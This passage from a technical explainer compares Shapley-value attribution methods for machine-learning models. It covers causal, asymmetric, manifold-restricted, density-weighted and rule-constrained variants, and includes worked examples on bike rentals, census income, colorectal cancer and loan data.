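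Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They assumed that the season affects the weather, and compared two days in 2012 at about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal attributions were almost the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. The causal attributions divided the credit between season and temperature, and differed between the days. This seems a more natural explanation, but the example has no correct answer to compare it with. Heskes and colleagues support their preference for the causal attributions with psychological theories of how people assign causes, and say that user studies are still needed to test whether practitioners benefit.

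The main drawback is that the method requires causal knowledge. The analyst must at least sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and decide for each group whether its members share a hidden cause or influence one another, though a full causal graph is not needed. The data alone cannot generally settle these choices. The method also does not prevent extrapolation. In the example, $v(\{2\})$ still combines $x_2 = 1$ with every value of $x_1$. Because the value function averages $f$, the attributions describe how changes in the world would affect the prediction, not the outcome.

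### Causal dependence plots

For a single feature, the standard marginal and conditional value functions trace the PD curve and the M-plot, respectively. The causal value function traces a causal dependence plot, in which an explicit causal model determines the values of the other features.

We can illustrate all three with the ten houses from the first section. The pricing formula is $100 + x_1 + 20x_2$. Suppose enlarging a house adds one room per 50 square metres, and the rest of the correlation between area and rooms has a common cause, such as the wealth of the first owners. To draw the causal curve, we set every house to the same area and adjust its number of rooms by that rule. For example, a house of 50 square metres with two rooms would have four rooms at 150 square metres.

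| Curve | At 50 m² | At 150 m² | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 230 | 330 | 100 |
| Causal dependence | 210 | 350 | 140 |
| M-plot | 206 | 354 | 148 |

The rise of 140 is the effect of the owner's extension described in the previous section. As in the linear example, the causal curve would equal the PD curve if area had no influence on rooms, and it would equal the M-plot if that influence explained the whole correlation.

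The curve's accuracy depends on the causal model. If the model is too simple, it can produce impossible inputs, as PD does. For example, one of the ten houses has 150 square metres and two rooms, and the rule above would give it no rooms at 50 square metres.

### Restricting the order in which features join

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but average only over the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. If one of three features is known to cause another, three of the six possible orders remain.

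If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the linear example, $x_1$ always joins first, which gives the attributions of $-0.4$ and $-0.6$ from Rozenfeld's analysis. The causal value above averages the results from this order and its reverse.

The method drops Shapley's symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable when one feature completely determines another, because it forces an equal split where an analyst may want to credit only the cause. The method can use partial knowledge of the causal order, and with no such knowledge it gives the ordinary conditional Shapley value. Because it conditions on observed values, it also avoids evaluating the model on impossible inputs, to the extent that the conditional distribution is estimated well.

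For a neural network trained on US census data to predict high incomes, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional attribution but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts later features that the model uses, such as occupation and working hours.

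They tested a reversed order on simulated college admissions. Women applied mostly to the more competitive department, and the college admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. When department was always placed before gender, the attribution of gender vanished in the first simulation but not in the second. The test worked, but it depends on the assumption that department choice is a fair reason for different admission rates. An analyst who thinks something pushes women towards the more competitive department would choose another order and reach a different conclusion.

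Time series have an undisputed order. For one-second brain recordings with 178 readings, the asymmetric attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 readings, so later readings added little. Frye and colleagues also trained separate networks on increasing numbers of initial readings and found that the cumulative attributions closely followed those networks' accuracy. This confirms that the attributions measure the information each reading adds to the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that they measure causes.

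Heskes and colleagues object that the method cannot distinguish a common cause from mutual influence, because in both cases it allows every order and conditions on the observed feature values. It would give $-0.05$ and $-0.95$ in the linear example even if neither feature influenced the other. They also object that a causal link can change the attributions even if it has zero strength. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature receives a quarter. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ precedes $x_2$, $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives one half, although the data and the model are the same.

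### Genes and disease stage

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use asymmetric values for a common problem in medicine. Adding genetic data to a model that already contains the stage of a disease often improves its predictions very little. But the genes may have influenced the stage, in which case the stage already carries much of their information.

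For a linear model with a gene variable $x_1$ that drives the disease stage $x_2$, both with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, they derive these attributions:

| Method | Gene variable | Disease stage |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $\beta_1 x_1$ | $\beta_2 x_2$ |
| Conditional | $\beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$ | $\beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1)$ |
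| Asymmetric | $(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1$ | $\beta_2(x_2 - \rho x_1)$ |

In this simple case, the gene's asymmetric attribution is its total effect on the prediction, which combines its direct effect and its effect through the stage. In a simulation with four variables, the gene variable's share of the explained variance was half that of another variable without the order, and twice that of the same variable with the order imposed.

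They then trained a random forest on 676 of 845 patients with colorectal cancer to predict survival without relapse. They measured accuracy on the rest by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. Refitting the model without the genes lowered its score only from 0.754 to 0.731, which suggests that genes hardly matter. The ordinary conditional calculation attributed to the genes 0.130 of the 0.254 by which the full model beat guessing. The asymmetric calculation raised this to 0.173 and lowered the amount attributed to disease stage from 0.091 to 0.062.

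Most of the difference from the refitted model therefore required no causal assumption. It arises because conditional Shapley values share credit among correlated features, while refitting measures only what the genes add to everything else. The further rise to 0.173 follows from the rule that genes come first, so it is not evidence that they act through disease stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the values causally without further assumptions. They did not use causal Shapley values because these would require knowing why the genes correlate with variables such as age, which clinical researchers often don't know.

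### Averaging only where there are data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, address predictions at unrealistic inputs without switching to the conditional distribution. Their method, ManifoldShap, averages over the same interventional distribution but only within a region $\mathcal{Z}$ where data occur:

$$v_{\mathcal{Z}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\big] .$$

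The region $\mathcal{Z}$ can contain all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, or be the smallest region that holds, say, 95 per cent of cases. If we treat the features only as inputs to the program, as Janzing and colleagues do, we first combine the known values with background rows, as in the marginal calculation. We then discard the combinations outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and average the predictions for the rest.

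Hooker and Mentch warned about this kind of trimming for PD curves, and it has the same side effect here. In the linear example, let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the smallest region with 95 per cent of cases. At $x_1 = 1$ it contains values of $x_2$ between about $-0.9$ and 2.3. Their average is 0.30, compared with 0 for the marginal distribution and 0.7 for the conditional. The attributions at $(1, 1)$ are 0.55 and $-1.55$, which lie between the marginal and conditional results. For the model $f = x_1$, the unused $x_2$ receives 0.15, which is less than the conditional 0.35 but not zero.

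Taufiq and colleagues prove several properties:

- If two models differ by at most $\delta$ within $\mathcal{Z}$, no coalition's value differs by more than $\delta$, whatever the models do elsewhere.
- Among averages with this kind of protection, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.
- The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction within $\mathcal{Z}$.
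- An unused feature receives zero if $\mathcal{Z}$ is a box, with a separate range for each feature that covers all its values.

When features are correlated, the dense region is usually a slanted shape rather than a box, so the last guarantee rarely applies. Taufiq and colleagues reply that data inside the region cannot distinguish a model that ignores a feature from one that uses it only to determine whether a point is inside. The definition also requires the explained case to lie within $\mathcal{Z}$, so a user may be unable to use the method to find out why a case is unusual.

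In their first experiment, the true outcome was $x_1$, and the unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.85 with it. Conditional attributions ranked $x_2$ first for more than 30 per cent of 500 cases, close to the 32 per cent that the two-feature formula predicts. ManifoldShap ranked it first for 4 per cent and the marginal method for none. They then changed the model only outside a region that holds 99.9 per cent of cases. After this change, the marginal method ranked $x_2$ first for more than half the cases, and ManifoldShap for about 10 per cent. By the first property above, ManifoldShap would not have changed if it had averaged only within the unaltered region, so its increase probably comes from approximating that region.

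A second experiment tested the methods on deliberately hidden bias. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants, and on crime data for US communities, the classifier used only a race variable for realistic inputs. For unrealistic inputs, it used two invented columns that correlated with race. The marginal and conditional methods both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first. This is an advantage over both standard methods, but the experiment used the same kind of classifier to hide the bias and to define $\mathcal{Z}$. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still distort the result by altering the model just inside the analyst's boundary. They also measured error as distance from the marginal attributions of the original model, a standard that a defender of the conditional version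 would not accept.

An earlier proposal, in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiplies each prediction by the density of its input instead of drawing a boundary. For a fixed baseline $x'$, the value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) ,$$

and a variant averages over many baselines. Predictions at rare inputs then count for little, so changing them has little influence on the attributions. But, as Taufiq and colleagues object, this explains the product of the model and the density, not the model. Let the features be independent and standard normal, and let $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels $f$ exactly. The product varies only with $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives zero although it is the only feature the model uses.

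### Features tied by exact rules

Some combinations of feature values are impossible by definition, so they can be excluded without estimating a density threshold. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) does this with rules from the database that supplied the data. The most important kind of rule is a functional dependency, in which one feature or set of features fixes the value of another. The method starts from the marginal average and keeps only combinations that satisfy the rules.

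In an example from Lee and colleagues, a lender's table contains each applicant's age and a life stage derived from it. One rejected applicant is 35 and therefore in the "middle" stage. Kernel SHAP combined the age of 35 with "older" from another row, and ranked life stage first with an attribution of 0.23. When the rule linking life stage to age was enforced, life stage received zero and age ranked first. Life stage adds nothing once age is known, but it could still receive credit in coalitions without age, because it narrows the possible ages. Lee and colleagues note that the attribution need not be exactly zero in other cases.

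Another experiment used a model that depends only on whether age exceeds 50, except at impossible combinations of inputs, where life stage shifts the output. Kernel SHAP produced impossible combinations in 31.8 per cent of its coalitions, compared with 4.8 per cent for a conditional estimator and 5.1 per cent for ManifoldShap. RelShap produced none and was the only method that always ranked age first.

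This comparison is weaker evidence about value functions than it appears. With these two features, drawing an age at random from those that fit a life stage is the same as drawing from the conditional distribution, so RelShap's definition matches the exact conditional value function. The conditional estimator broke the rule because it was an imperfect estimate. By the same definition, age and life stage should tie for young applicants if none of them is over 50, since either feature alone determines the prediction. Age always won, however, so the result probably also depends on details of the software or on how it counts ties.

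The method solves the problem that Kumar and colleagues raised with calculated features such as $x_3 = x_1x_2$, since a rule can determine $x_3$ once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known. It does not rule out combinations that are merely rare, such as a house of 30 square metres with ten rooms, because no database rule forbids them.

RelShap can also search the data for dependencies, but it can find false ones. It accepts a dependency if no value of the first feature occurs with two different values of the second. The eight houses in the nearest-neighbour example all have different areas, so RelShap would accept that area determines the number of rooms. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the dependencies before applying them and warn that false ones from small data sets would carry over into the explanations.

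An optional mode that traces values back to the source tables carries a similar risk. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so knowing the age also determines that person's employment and total transactions. Age then receives credit for everything in the row because no other applicant is 35, as happened when Sundararajan and Najmi averaged over exact matches.
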